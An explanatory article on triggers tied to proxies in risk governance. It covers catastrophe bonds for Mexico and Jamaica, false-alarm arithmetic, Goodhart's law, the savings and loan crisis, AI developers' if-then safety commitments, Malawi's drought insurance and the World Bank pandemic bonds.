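# Triggers tied to proxies in risk governance, and how proxies miss the underlying risk

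## What is a trigger tied to a proxy?

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specified response when a measure crosses a specified level. Insurers and bank regulators have long used triggers, and AI developers and lawmakers have adopted them more recently. A catastrophe bond pays a government after a sufficiently strong hurricane. Some bank debt turns into shares when the bank's capital runs low, and some laws put extra duties on an AI model once its training has used more than a set number of computing operations. In each case the measure is a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for a less observable harm or risk. Very low air pressure during a hurricane usually goes with wrecked houses, but either can occur without the other, and a trigger that depends only on air pressure will then produce the wrong response.

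### The five parts

Investors in a catastrophe bond lend money and earn interest, but they lose principal to the sponsor (the party that wanted the cover) if a defined disaster happens. One $100 million class of notes in MultiCat Mexico, a 2012 bond, covered hurricanes this way, and the arrangement has five parts.

The feared harm was hurricane damage in Mexico and the resulting bill for Fonden, the country's disaster fund. The proxy was the air pressure at the storm's centre, which falls as a hurricane gets stronger. The contract had two thresholds. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that investors would lose everything if the central pressure was 920 millibars or less, and half if it was between 921 and 932. The response was the payment to Fonden. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) supplied the storm data, and a private firm, AIR Worldwide, put them through the contract's formula as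 the "calculation agent".

The response can scale with the proxy instead of coming in steps. Under the terms in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), for instance, the payout rises from 30% to 100% of the principal as the pressure falls.

Central pressure is a reasonable proxy for hurricane damage. *Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, in this case hurricanes ranked by strength and by damage, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For storms that struck the continental United States between 1900 and 2018, *Surface pressure a more skillful predictor of normalized hurricane damage* reports a rank correlation of 0.77 for central pressure and 0.66 for maximum wind speed. The correlation for pressure is fairly strong, but many storms still rank differently by pressure than by damage.

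### How external is the reading?

Insurers call a trigger "parametric" when it depends on a physical or numerical reading, such as pressure or wind speed. These triggers are appealing partly because the reading comes from outside, so neither Mexico nor the investors could decide what the pressure had been. But a reading can be more or less external, and even an official weather reading involves more judgement than one might expect.

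Hurricane Patricia hit Mexico in October 2015. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first estimated the pressure at landfall at 920 millibars, exactly the level for a full payout from the MultiCat catastrophe bond. After reviewing more data, including readings from automatic weather stations on the coast and from a storm chaser's instrument, it concluded that the storm had weakened faster than it had thought. The final figure was 932 millibars, with an uncertainty of 2 to 3 millibars, according to *NHC's Patricia pressure uncertainty could be unhelpful for MultiCat*, an article in Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds.

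That did not settle the payout, because the contract used the pressure at the point where the storm entered a box on the map, and the box began offshore. The NHC's track had no reading there, so AIR Worldwide had to draw a straight line between the previous point on the track (878 millibars) and landfall (932). Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* reports that one market source who did the same calculation got about 923 millibars on entry. Investors lost half their principal, $50 million. They would have lost the other $50 million if the pressure had been roughly 3 millibars lower, a difference about as large as the uncertainty that the NHC had attached to its own landfall figure. The decision took about three and a half months. If it had taken much longer, the contract would have required the use of the NHC's original data, which pointed towards a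 full loss.

Still, nobody with money at stake chose the number. Other triggers are less independent of the parties to the deal. *A Tale of Two Triggers* (Dubinsky, 2013), a presentation for actuaries, lists the usual types. A parametric trigger uses the reported physical facts of the event. A modelled-loss trigger feeds those facts into a computer model of the sponsor's portfolio. An industry index trigger uses the total losses of all insurers in the market, and an indemnity trigger uses the sponsor's own losses. According to Dubinsky, the triggers that are most transparent to investors tend to match the sponsor's actual losses least closely.

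A score that a company reports about itself is at the internal end. An AI developer's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities or risks require which safeguards, may call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level on a test. If the developer also picks the test, runs it and announces the result, then it measures whether the safeguards are required and would also bear their cost. An indemnity trigger has a similar weakness, since the sponsor assesses its own losses, but it at least measures the harm itself, while a self-reported test score is only a proxy.

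### Missed triggers, false triggers and the arithmetic of rare harms

A missed trigger occurs when the harm or danger is present but the proxy does not cross the threshold, and a false trigger occurs when the proxy crosses the threshold although the harm or danger is absent. Artemis' *Basis Risk* illustrates both with hurricanes. A weak but very wet storm can cause massive floods without setting off a payout, while a technically strong one can set off a payout although the sponsor has lost nothing. In an actual missed trigger, Jamaica's bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, although the prime minister had declared the island a disaster area (Insurance Journal, 2025).

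Insurers and financiers use *basis risk* to mean the chance that a payout tied to a proxy differs from the actual loss, including when the payout is made but is too small or too large. Usage varies, and the rating agency AM Best, as quoted by Artemis, mentions only the case in which the sponsor has a loss and the bond pays too little or nothing. Sponsors fear this error, while investors have reason to care about false triggers because their money pays for them.

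How often each error occurs depends on the quality of the proxy and, to a surprising extent, on how rare the harm is. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 storms, banks or AI models are harmful, and that the proxy crosses the threshold for 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Trigger does not fire | 4 | 931 | 935 |
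| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The trigger fires 65 times, and 16 of those cases (25%) are harmful. It catches 80% of the harmful cases and misses the other 4. The proxy is still useful, because a case that sets off the trigger is about twelve times as likely to be harmful as a case picked at random. Most of the alarms are false because harmless cases are so much more common than harmful ones. Only 5% of the 980 harmless cases set off the trigger, but that is enough to produce 49 false alarms.

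In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the share of harmful cases in which the trigger fires, and *f* the share of harmless cases in which it fires, then

share of firings that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

How often the proxy is right when it fires depends heavily on how common harm is. The same proxy would be right 80% of the time if 200 of the 1,000 cases were harmful, but only about 3% of the time if 2 were. When harms are rare, this figure improves most if the trigger fires less often on harmless cases. A trigger that caught all 20 harms, with the same 5% error on harmless cases, would still be right in only 29% of its firings. Keeping the original detection rate and cutting that error to 1% would raise the figure to 62%.

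Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then assumed a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson assumed these rates rather than measuring them. He also assumed that a security officer who received so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, which seems plausible.

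Moving the threshold does not solve this problem, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose a looser threshold catches 18 harms in the 1,000 cases instead of 16, but also fires in 10% of harmless cases. It then misses 2 harms and produces 98 false triggers, so only 16% of firings are correct. Axelsson notes the extreme case, a detector that flags everything and so misses nothing.

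Whether 25% is good enough depends on how bad the response is compared with the harm it prevents. That hit rate would be excellent for a fire alarm but could be intolerable for a rule that closes a bank. In the original example, 65 responses deal with 16 harms, so if the response fully prevents the harm, the trigger is worthwhile whenever a harm is more than about four times as bad as a response. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that fire alarms are well worth having even though most are false, because leaving a building is a small inconvenience. It also cites a rough calculation about mass surveillance for terrorist plots, with tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat and heavy losses of money and liberty.

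Judging a trigger requires both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, because the false-alarm rate alone can make the trigger look better than it is. In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that the National Weather Service had met its false-alarm goal for tornado warnings in 9 of 12 years, but had consistently fallen short of its goals for detecting tornadoes and for warning people early enough.

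### Four ways in which proxy and harm come apart

The 80% and 5% in the example are fixed, but in practice they may be poor from the start or drift. This can happen in four main ways.

A proxy may be only weakly related to the harm from the start. A storm's central pressure is a poor predictor of its rainfall, so a bond triggered by pressure alone can fail to pay out after a flood, even if the National Hurricane Center measures the pressure accurately.

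The proxy may lag behind the risk. For example, a bank calculates its capital ratio from periodic accounts, so losses can build for weeks before the ratio changes.

The proxy may change because of the trigger itself or because of the people whose conduct it measures. For example, shareholders who expect a low share price to set off a conversion of debt into new shares may sell, which lowers the price further. Similarly, a developer who knows which test counts can train a model for that test.

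A proxy may track the underlying risk less closely as conditions change. In 2015/16, a drought policy for Malawi at first paid nothing because its model was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow. Many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, which fared badly in that season's rains. The insurer, African Risk Capacity (2016), corrected the assumption after fieldwork and paid about $8.1 million.

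Goodhart's law is about proxies that react. Its best-known version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated the law in 1975, in a remark about monetary policy. Goodhart (2006) repeats the original version, in which a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it to control something. Keith Hoskin reworded it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern made it popular a year later, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

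Later writers have stretched the law to cover cases in which nobody reacts at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy, and who sets a threshold on the proxy. They distinguish four effects:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some random noise. Anyone who selects the cases with the highest readings also selects those in which the noise happened to point upwards, so the true level in those cases is on average lower than the reading. No choice of imperfect measure avoids this.
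- Extremal: the relationship held in ordinary conditions and fails in extreme ones. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what their makers designed them for.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who alters the marks changes the measure and leaves the learning where it was.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the regulator's choice of measure.

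The first two can affect a bond triggered by a hurricane's pressure reading, even if nobody tries to influence the reading. The adversarial effect requires a person or an organisation with a reason to influence it. This scheme doesn't include lag, which is one reason to keep lag as a separate item in the list of four above.

The damage from optimising a proxy also varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not too rare, the highest scores can come mainly from cases with a huge gap, and chasing the score can then harm the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of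 these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. For a trigger, that will depend largely on how much the response would burden the party being measured and how easily that party can change the reading.

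## Why tie a response to a proxy instead of judging the danger directly?

A regulator examining a bank, or a panel studying an AI model, can take in far more than a single reading captures. Tying the response to a proxy discards that information and means accepting the errors described above. There are four main arguments for doing so anyway: people with discretion put off costly action, outsiders can check a reading more easily than a judgement, a trigger saves time, and people who disagree about a danger may still agree on a trigger. The arguments about delay and speed are arguments for fixing the response in advance, and they favour a proxy only because such a response needs something observable to set it off.

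### Commitment

Suppose a regulator can close a failing bank today at a cost of 10. If she waits, there is a 60% chance that the bank collapses at a cost of 25, and a 40% chance that it recovers at no cost. Waiting costs 15 on average, so she should close the bank. But she takes the blame for a closure now, while a collapse may come after she has left the job. If she counts later costs at half their value, waiting seems to cost 7.5, so she waits.

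If someone had asked her a year earlier, both costs would have been in the future, so she would have halved both, compared 5 with 7.5, and chosen closure. She therefore prefers closure when she plans ahead but delay when the day comes. A rule that she accepts in advance and cannot easily undo would hold her to the better choice.

Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency, when a plan that was best at the time it was made no longer looks best when it has to be carried out. The classic paper, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), describes a different cause, which is that other people anticipate what policymakers will do. Kydland and Prescott assume policymakers who give later costs their full weight, and they write that the problem is "not due to myopia". In their example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once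 houses stand there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but the outcome is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

Both mechanisms can operate in banking, one of the examples in *Time Consistency*, from the economics blog Money and Banking. A regulator may put off closing a bank because the harm from delay comes later, and bank owners who expect leniency may take bigger risks.

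A commitment also binds the regulator when the proxy is wrong. With the costs above, closing a bank is worthwhile only if its chance of collapse exceeds 40% (10 divided by 25). If the proxy is right 25% of the times it fires, like the one in the earlier table, she would have to close banks at a cost of 10 each to avoid an average loss of 6.25. Waiting, as she tends to do, would then be the better policy, though only by luck.

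### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", lent their deposits as long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, let most of them stay open, a practice known as forbearance.

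The FDIC history puts the eventual cost of the crisis at about $160 billion. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts it at $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion. Their estimate excludes interest on the money the government borrowed for the clean-up, since adding it to the sum borrowed would count the same cost twice. Some published estimates, running as high as $500 billion, included that interest.

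The gap between $25 billion and $160 billion overstates the cost of delay, because the larger figure also covers thrifts that were still solvent in 1982 and failed later. The Congressional Budget Office tried to isolate that cost and estimated that the failure to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent accounted for $66 billion of a $127 billion bill (American Banker, *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*). A critic objected that the office had trusted the thrifts' own book values, and the office replied in American Banker's *Budget Office Took Pains in Estimating Bailout* that he had misread its method. The exact figure is uncertain, but delay was clearly expensive. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess?* also finds that the cost of delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, though not in every year.

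Part of the reason is that insolvent thrifts gambled. Their owners had little left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to care how the thrifts invested their money. After Congress and several states let thrifts make riskier investments, the industry's assets grew by 56% in three years. Empire Savings in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

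Some evidence suggests that officials waited because they undercounted later costs. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add* argues that lenient accounting protected the reputations and careers of top officials. Thomas Woodward, a congressional economist cited in the Cleveland Federal Reserve's *Economic Commentary* (1993), thought that some advocates of forbearance wanted to postpone the costs "so that they will be incurred on someone else's watch". But many officials sincerely believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates did fall sharply, and many traditional thrifts became profitable again, although *Economic Commentary* reports that most of the troubled ones never recovered.

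The thrifts' insurance fund also held only $6.3 billion at the end of 1982, about a quarter of what the closures would have cost. A rule requiring closure would not have provided the rest of the money.

A threshold does little to commit officials who can move it, as the thrift regulators could. Thrifts had to hold net worth of at least 5% of their insured deposits, but the Bank Board lowered this to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982, and it also loosened the accounting rules. When it later wanted to crack down, it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent under its own lax definition. In 1991, Congress tried to bind bank regulators more firmly through prompt corrective action, which requires set responses at set capital levels.

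Discretion did less damage with mutual savings banks, a similar kind of lender that had the same trouble with interest rates. The FDIC, which insured them, also allowed some of them forbearance, but at far lower cost. It had the money to close failing banks, and it restricted the growth of those it kept open. This account comes partly from the FDIC itself, but the national commission also judged its forbearance more successful. The 1980s are therefore strong evidence against giving discretion to a regulator that is short of money and close to its industry, but much weaker evidence against discretion in general.

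### Readings that outsiders can check

A promise is worth more when outsiders can check whether it is due. A contract that pays "if the damage is serious" leaves room for dispute over what counts as serious. If it pays when air pressure reaches a stated level, a court can look up the reading.

An external reading, which the insured party cannot inflate, also reduces moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk or less care when someone else bears the loss. The thrifts' gambling was an example. Suppose a city could spend $5 million on sea walls that would cut the damage from a major hurricane from $100 million to $80 million. If an insurer reimburses all damage, the insurer gets the $20 million saving and the city has no financial reason to build. A parametric policy that pays $100 million at a given pressure pays the same with or without the walls, so if the storm comes, the city is $15 million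 better off for having built them.

The weakness of this argument is that a figure can be easy to check and still mean very little, as the thrifts' accounts show. Suppose a healthy thrift took over a failed one that owed depositors $100,000 and held mortgages worth only $80,000 at current interest rates. The buyer could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982, the Bank Board let thrifts write this asset off over as long as 40 years instead of 10. By the end of 1983, goodwill stood at $22 billion, or 67% of the capital that the industry reported under the regulator's rules. An auditor could have confirmed these figures, but the goodwill represented a shortfall in assets. Because enforcement depended on reported capital, counting goodwill as capital also made it harder for the Bank Board to act.

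### Rules, standards and rare catastrophes

Courts can check judgements about danger, as they routinely do when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. Lawyers call "take reasonable care" a standard and a speed limit a rule, and most triggers are rules in this sense.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone must decide its content beforehand. A standard tends to cost more to use, because people must work out what it requires when they decide how to act, and a court must do so again afterwards. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after 10 cases. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and are much alike.

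A trigger for a rare catastrophe can still be worth setting in advance, because the relevant number is how often someone applies the rule, which can be far higher than the number of disasters. A capital rule applies to every bank in every reporting period, even if hardly any bank fails. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Compliance matters more for catastrophes, because a court that decides afterward what the careful course would have been can no longer prevent the disaster, and the party at fault may be unable to pay for the damage.

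Rarity does make the threshold harder to set. Regulators can base a speed limit on data from thousands of accidents, but for an unprecedented disaster they have to guess. Their first guess will probably be wrong, and there may be no events they can use to correct it.

Kaplow separates the question of whether a law gets its content before or after people act from the question of how detailed the law is. A rule fixed in advance can still be complex. For example, it could require two measures to agree or set different thresholds for different cases. Much of the error in a trigger comes from relying on one simple measure, and a response can be fixed in advance without doing that.

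### Speed

One reason for AI companies to set thresholds in advance is that they might have no time to react once a harm appeared. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives this reason and says the effects of the worst risks could be immediate or irreversible. If a developer has already chosen its response, it only needs to notice that the threshold has been crossed.

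But a trigger can't fire until its proxy has been measured, which can be slow. The MultiCat payout took months to settle, and thrift supervisors sometimes received examination reports months after the date the reports described. The response may also take time. If safeguards take a year to build, a trigger that fires when the danger arrives is a year late. An earlier threshold gives more warning but causes more false triggers.

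Much of the speed of a triggered response comes from preparation. An official with a finished plan and the authority to use it could act about as quickly without a trigger. The trigger's advantage is that she can't delay the response by finding reasons to wait.

### Agreement between people who disagree

The argument from agreement has been especially influential in AI policy. Holden Karnofsky made it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after helping to develop the idea the year before. He called for "if-then commitments," under which, if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks along these lines.

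People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability is coming can still accept a commitment to add safeguards once a trigger is met. Those who expect the capability soon think the safeguards will follow before long, and those who expect it never to arrive think the commitment will require little more than some testing.

In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in a form that reliably keeps a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that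 terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet these conditions, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to give it to novices and see whether they could build and release a weapon, which is plainly unacceptable. Researchers could instead set volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future model and advise novices over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most and help researchers design quicker tests. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

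The capability is a proxy for the danger, and the quiz is in turn a proxy for the capability. The quiz is deliberately easier than helping to build a weapon. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but one that does well may still be a poor one, so low scores are more informative than high ones. Karnofsky suggests using this difference in difficulty as a buffer, with safeguards required once tests indicate that the capability may be near.

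He acknowledged that the science was very young, and he thought many of the tests and safeguards could soon look ill-conceived. He did not expect voluntary commitments to restrain companies that saw large commercial opportunities, so he wanted regulation eventually. Because careful developers might also fall behind reckless ones, he would let early commitments include an escape clause allowing a company to stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model. He also thought the approach suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

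Whether people can agree on the rule depends on what they disagree about. Suppose, as before, that the response means a loss of 10 and the harm a loss of 25, and that the response prevents the harm. One person thinks there is a 90% chance that the sign will appear within five years, and another thinks 5%. If both believe that the sign would mean a 60% chance of harm, both expect to lose 15 by ignoring it and 10 by responding, so both should accept the rule despite their disagreement about timing.

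If the second person instead thinks the sign would mean only a 10% chance of harm, he expects to lose 2.5 by ignoring it and should refuse to spend 10. The two now disagree about whether the proxy tracks the danger, and an if-then rule cannot avoid that disagreement. The same difficulty arises with missed triggers. Someone who thinks a model could be dangerous and still do badly on the tests will not be much reassured by a low score. Karnofsky accepts that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that people who consider the risks huge and imminent may find the approach too lax.

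Even a sincere agreement can break down once the warning sign appears. A sceptic may agree to a rule because he expects it never to affect him, and a high score then gives him a reason to question the test, perhaps by arguing that the model had memorised similar questions from its training data. If the score is low, the worried side can reply that better prompting or extra tools would have raised it. Either could be right, since Karnofsky lists both as real problems with tests. The parties need to agree beforehand on the tripwire, how to run the test and who interprets the result.

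## How often do index-based insurance payouts miss the real loss?

Index-based insurance pays according to an index, a number calculated from readings such as rainfall or air pressure, instead of the policyholder's own loss. Catastrophe bonds pay out too rarely for experience to show how often the index and the loss disagree. According to Artemis, Jamaica's 2024 bond had a modelled 2.34% chance of paying anything in a given year, or about once in 43 years. Insurance for farmers and herders provides better evidence, because researchers can compare payouts with losses across hundreds of households after a single drought. In northern Kenya, fully insured herders would still have carried most of their original risk.

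### Accuracy against speed

Catastrophe bonds use the four types of trigger introduced earlier: indemnity, modelled loss, industry index and parametric. Suppose an insurer buys $50 million of cover for hurricane losses above $100 million, and a storm then costs it $140 million. It needs $40 million. What it gets could depend entirely on the type of trigger, as in this invented case:

| Trigger | Reading after the storm | Payout |
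|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The insurer's own claims come to $140 million | $40 million |
| Modelled loss | A computer model puts its claims at $115 million | $15 million |
| Industry index | All insurers together lose $9 billion; the threshold is $10 billion | Nothing |
| Parametric | Central pressure is 936 millibars; the threshold is 930 | Nothing |

The model might have underestimated the flooding. The industry index might have stayed low because the storm hit a stretch of coast where this insurer has more customers than its rivals. The pressure might have stayed too high to trigger a payout because the storm was broad and slow instead of intense. Another storm could trigger payouts that exceed the insurer's losses, for instance if its pressure fell to 925 millibars over empty farmland.

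The indemnity trigger is the most accurate, but someone has to add up the claims first, which can take months or years. A parametric trigger needs only the storm data and a formula. A modeled-loss trigger falls in between. An opinion piece in Insurance Journal notes that catastrophe models usually predict losses from hurricanes and earthquakes better than losses from smaller, more frequent events such as thunderstorms.

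Insurers have mostly preferred accurate payouts. Artemis' *Is ‘basis risk’ the right question when considering parametric triggers?* (2015) reports that parametric bonds made up almost 45% of each year's new issues from 2001 to 2003, but only 0.7% in 2014, before recovering to 15% in 2015. Indemnity triggers had taken over as investors became more sophisticated and insurers looked for cover that fitted the rest of their reinsurance.

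Some investors declined to buy a 2015 parametric bond for Amtrak, the American passenger railway, because a storm might trigger a payout without causing a major loss for insurers. But Amtrak wanted cover for storm surges that flooded its tracks and trains, regardless of insurers' losses. A payout that those investors would have considered a false trigger could have matched Amtrak's loss well.

Governments have more reason to choose speed because they need cash immediately for shelters and road clearance, and because much of a country's loss never becomes an insurance claim that could be counted. The World Bank describes payment within weeks, without any assessment of actual losses, as part of the design of Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, issued in 2021.

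### Jamaica, Beryl and Melissa

Jamaica replaced that bond in 2024 with $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons (World Bank, 2024). Investors received a risk margin of 7% a year on top of ordinary interest, compared with 4.4% on the first bond. Donors had financed the first bond, but Jamaica paid for the new cover itself, at $10.5 million a year according to Fitch Ratings, as quoted by Artemis.

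The contract divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, according to CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024). (The V20 is a group of countries highly exposed to climate change.) To trigger a payout, a storm had to pass through a box with a central pressure at or below that box's threshold. The smallest payout was 30% of the principal, or $45 million, and payouts from several boxes could add up.

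Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. That morning, when the storm was 125 miles from Kingston, its pressure was 952 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Beryl Intermediate Advisory Number 19A* (2024). It then weakened, and Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* gives its pressure as 959 millibars at the closest approach and 961 afterwards. In that early analysis, the storm crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. The nearest box it missed had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different track might have produced a payout at the same pressure.

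Later accounts suggest an even narrower miss. A fund manager quoted by Insurance Journal said the storm's path crossed six boxes and the pressure was too high in all of them. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's, the risk-modelling and ratings company, told Fortune that the reading was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones".

Jamaica's damage and losses from Hurricane Beryl came to 32.2 billion Jamaican dollars, or 1.1% of GDP, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024). *Jamaica's DRF strategy effectively managed Beryl losses* (Musselwhite, 2025) gives the total as about US$200 million. The bond paid nothing. If Beryl had barely met the threshold in one box, Jamaica would have received the $45 million minimum, so the narrow miss probably cost it much less than the full $150 million.

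People still disagree about whether the trigger failed. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), the V20 group argues that such rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. World Bank officials reply that these bonds are for rare, extreme events, that the terms were clear from the start and that looser triggers would cost more. Jamaica's finance minister at the time, quoted by Artemis, said the bond would certainly have paid if the storm's centre had crossed the island.

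The disagreement is largely about which harm the bond was meant to cover. If it was meant to cover hurricane damage of any size, the trigger failed for Beryl. But Jamaica had bought the bond for disasters that would overwhelm its savings, credit lines and other insurance, which Beryl did not. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, a London-based disaster finance organisation, concluded that these other arrangements had provided enough money (Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*). By that narrower standard, paying nothing was defensible. It is still uncomfortable that a storm causing the same damage from a slightly different position could have triggered a payout of at least $45 million.

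Hurricane Melissa clearly met the conditions for a full payout from Jamaica's catastrophe bond. It struck on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 miles an hour and a central pressure of 892 millibars, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. The bond paid in full for any reading below 900 millibars in any of its geographic boxes. The storm's estimated pressure was still 921 when it left the north coast, so the readings from several boxes together might have triggered a full payout even without the 900 rule.

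The World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025) records that the calculation agent confirmed the full $150 million payout nine days after landfall, and that the money arrived on 1 December, 34 days after the storm. MultiCat Mexico's investors had waited about three and a half months just for a decision. Artemis explains that Jamaica's bond used storm-track data available almost at once, while older bonds waited for a reanalysed track. This probably explains part of the difference. The reanalysed figures should be more accurate, so the faster design comes with some extra measurement error.

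Even a correct, full payout covered only a small part of the loss. The World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's 2024 GDP, and the $150 million payout was 1.7% of that damage. A later estimate in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica After Hurricane Melissa* puts total damage and losses at $12.2 billion. The gap between payout and loss comes from the amount of cover Jamaica bought, so a better trigger would not have closed it. Jamaica also received nearly $92 million from a regional insurance pool, including $21.1 million under a separate policy for heavy rainfall.

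In May 2026 Jamaica bought a larger bond, with $200 million of cover at a risk margin of 6.75%, according to the World Bank (2026). The modelled chance of a payout is 3.86% a year, and the average modelled loss to investors is 2.48% of principal, up from 1.5% in 2024. The expected payout per dollar of risk margin therefore rose from about 21 cents to about 37 cents. This seems to contradict the claim that a more responsive bond must cost more, but a different firm did the modelling in 2026, so part of the increase may come from the new model. Investor demand also affects the price, and investors ordered more of the 2026 bond than the World Bank had planned to sell.

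### Malawi and the wrong maize

Pressure was at least a direct measurement of the storm. Payouts under Malawi's drought policy depended on a figure calculated in several steps, and one wrong assumption in an early step made the final figure wrong.

African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by the African Union, calculates payouts from satellite estimates of rainfall. Its software compares the rainfall with the water a crop needs at each stage of growth, uses the shortfall to estimate how many people are affected, and multiplies that number by the cost of helping each person. The policy pays if the total exceeds an agreed level. Malawi paid a premium of about $4.7 million for the 2015/16 season, according to *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), a critical report by the charity ActionAid.

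Malawi's president declared a national disaster in April 2016, and official assessments found that more than 6 million people needed food aid. The model's first estimate was about 21,000 people, far too few for a payout. The software assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. Maize is especially sensitive to drought around flowering, so the same dry weeks can ruin one variety and do much less harm to another that flowers later.

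After the insurer corrected the assumption, it agreed in November to pay the $8.1 million. The money reached Malawi in January 2017, about nine months after the disaster declaration. The payout exceeded the premium but came to little more than a dollar for each person in need.

The correction required judgement after the event, which a parametric policy is supposed to make unnecessary. Malawi would have received nothing without the correction, but the country still lost the main advantage of an index, which is fast payment. A government that relies on such corrections depends on its insurer's goodwill, and investors in a bond might be less willing to reopen a calculation that had favoured them.

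### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a different weakness. The trigger conditions meant to distinguish a major international outbreak from a local one also delayed or blocked payouts.

The Bank created the scheme after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people while aid arrived slowly. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. For Ebola, the contract would pay $45 million only after at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. The payout would rise to $90 million at 750 deaths and $150 million at 2,500.

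An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 and killed about 2,300 people over nearly two years. The total number of deaths was high enough for the $90 million payout, but the bonds paid nothing because they also required more deaths in a second country than the handful in Uganda. That condition suited the West African epidemic, which had spread through three countries, but it was a poor measure of how much help Congo needed. Congo did receive tens of millions of dollars from the scheme's separate cash fund, which officials could release at their discretion.

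The economist Olga Jonas, who had coordinated the World Bank's response to avian flu, criticised the design in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola* (2019). Her main objection was that an outbreak is cheapest to stop when few people have died, and a trigger based on deaths releases money only after that point. She thought that even with a lower death threshold, the bonds would have been a poor substitute for spending on public health beforehand.

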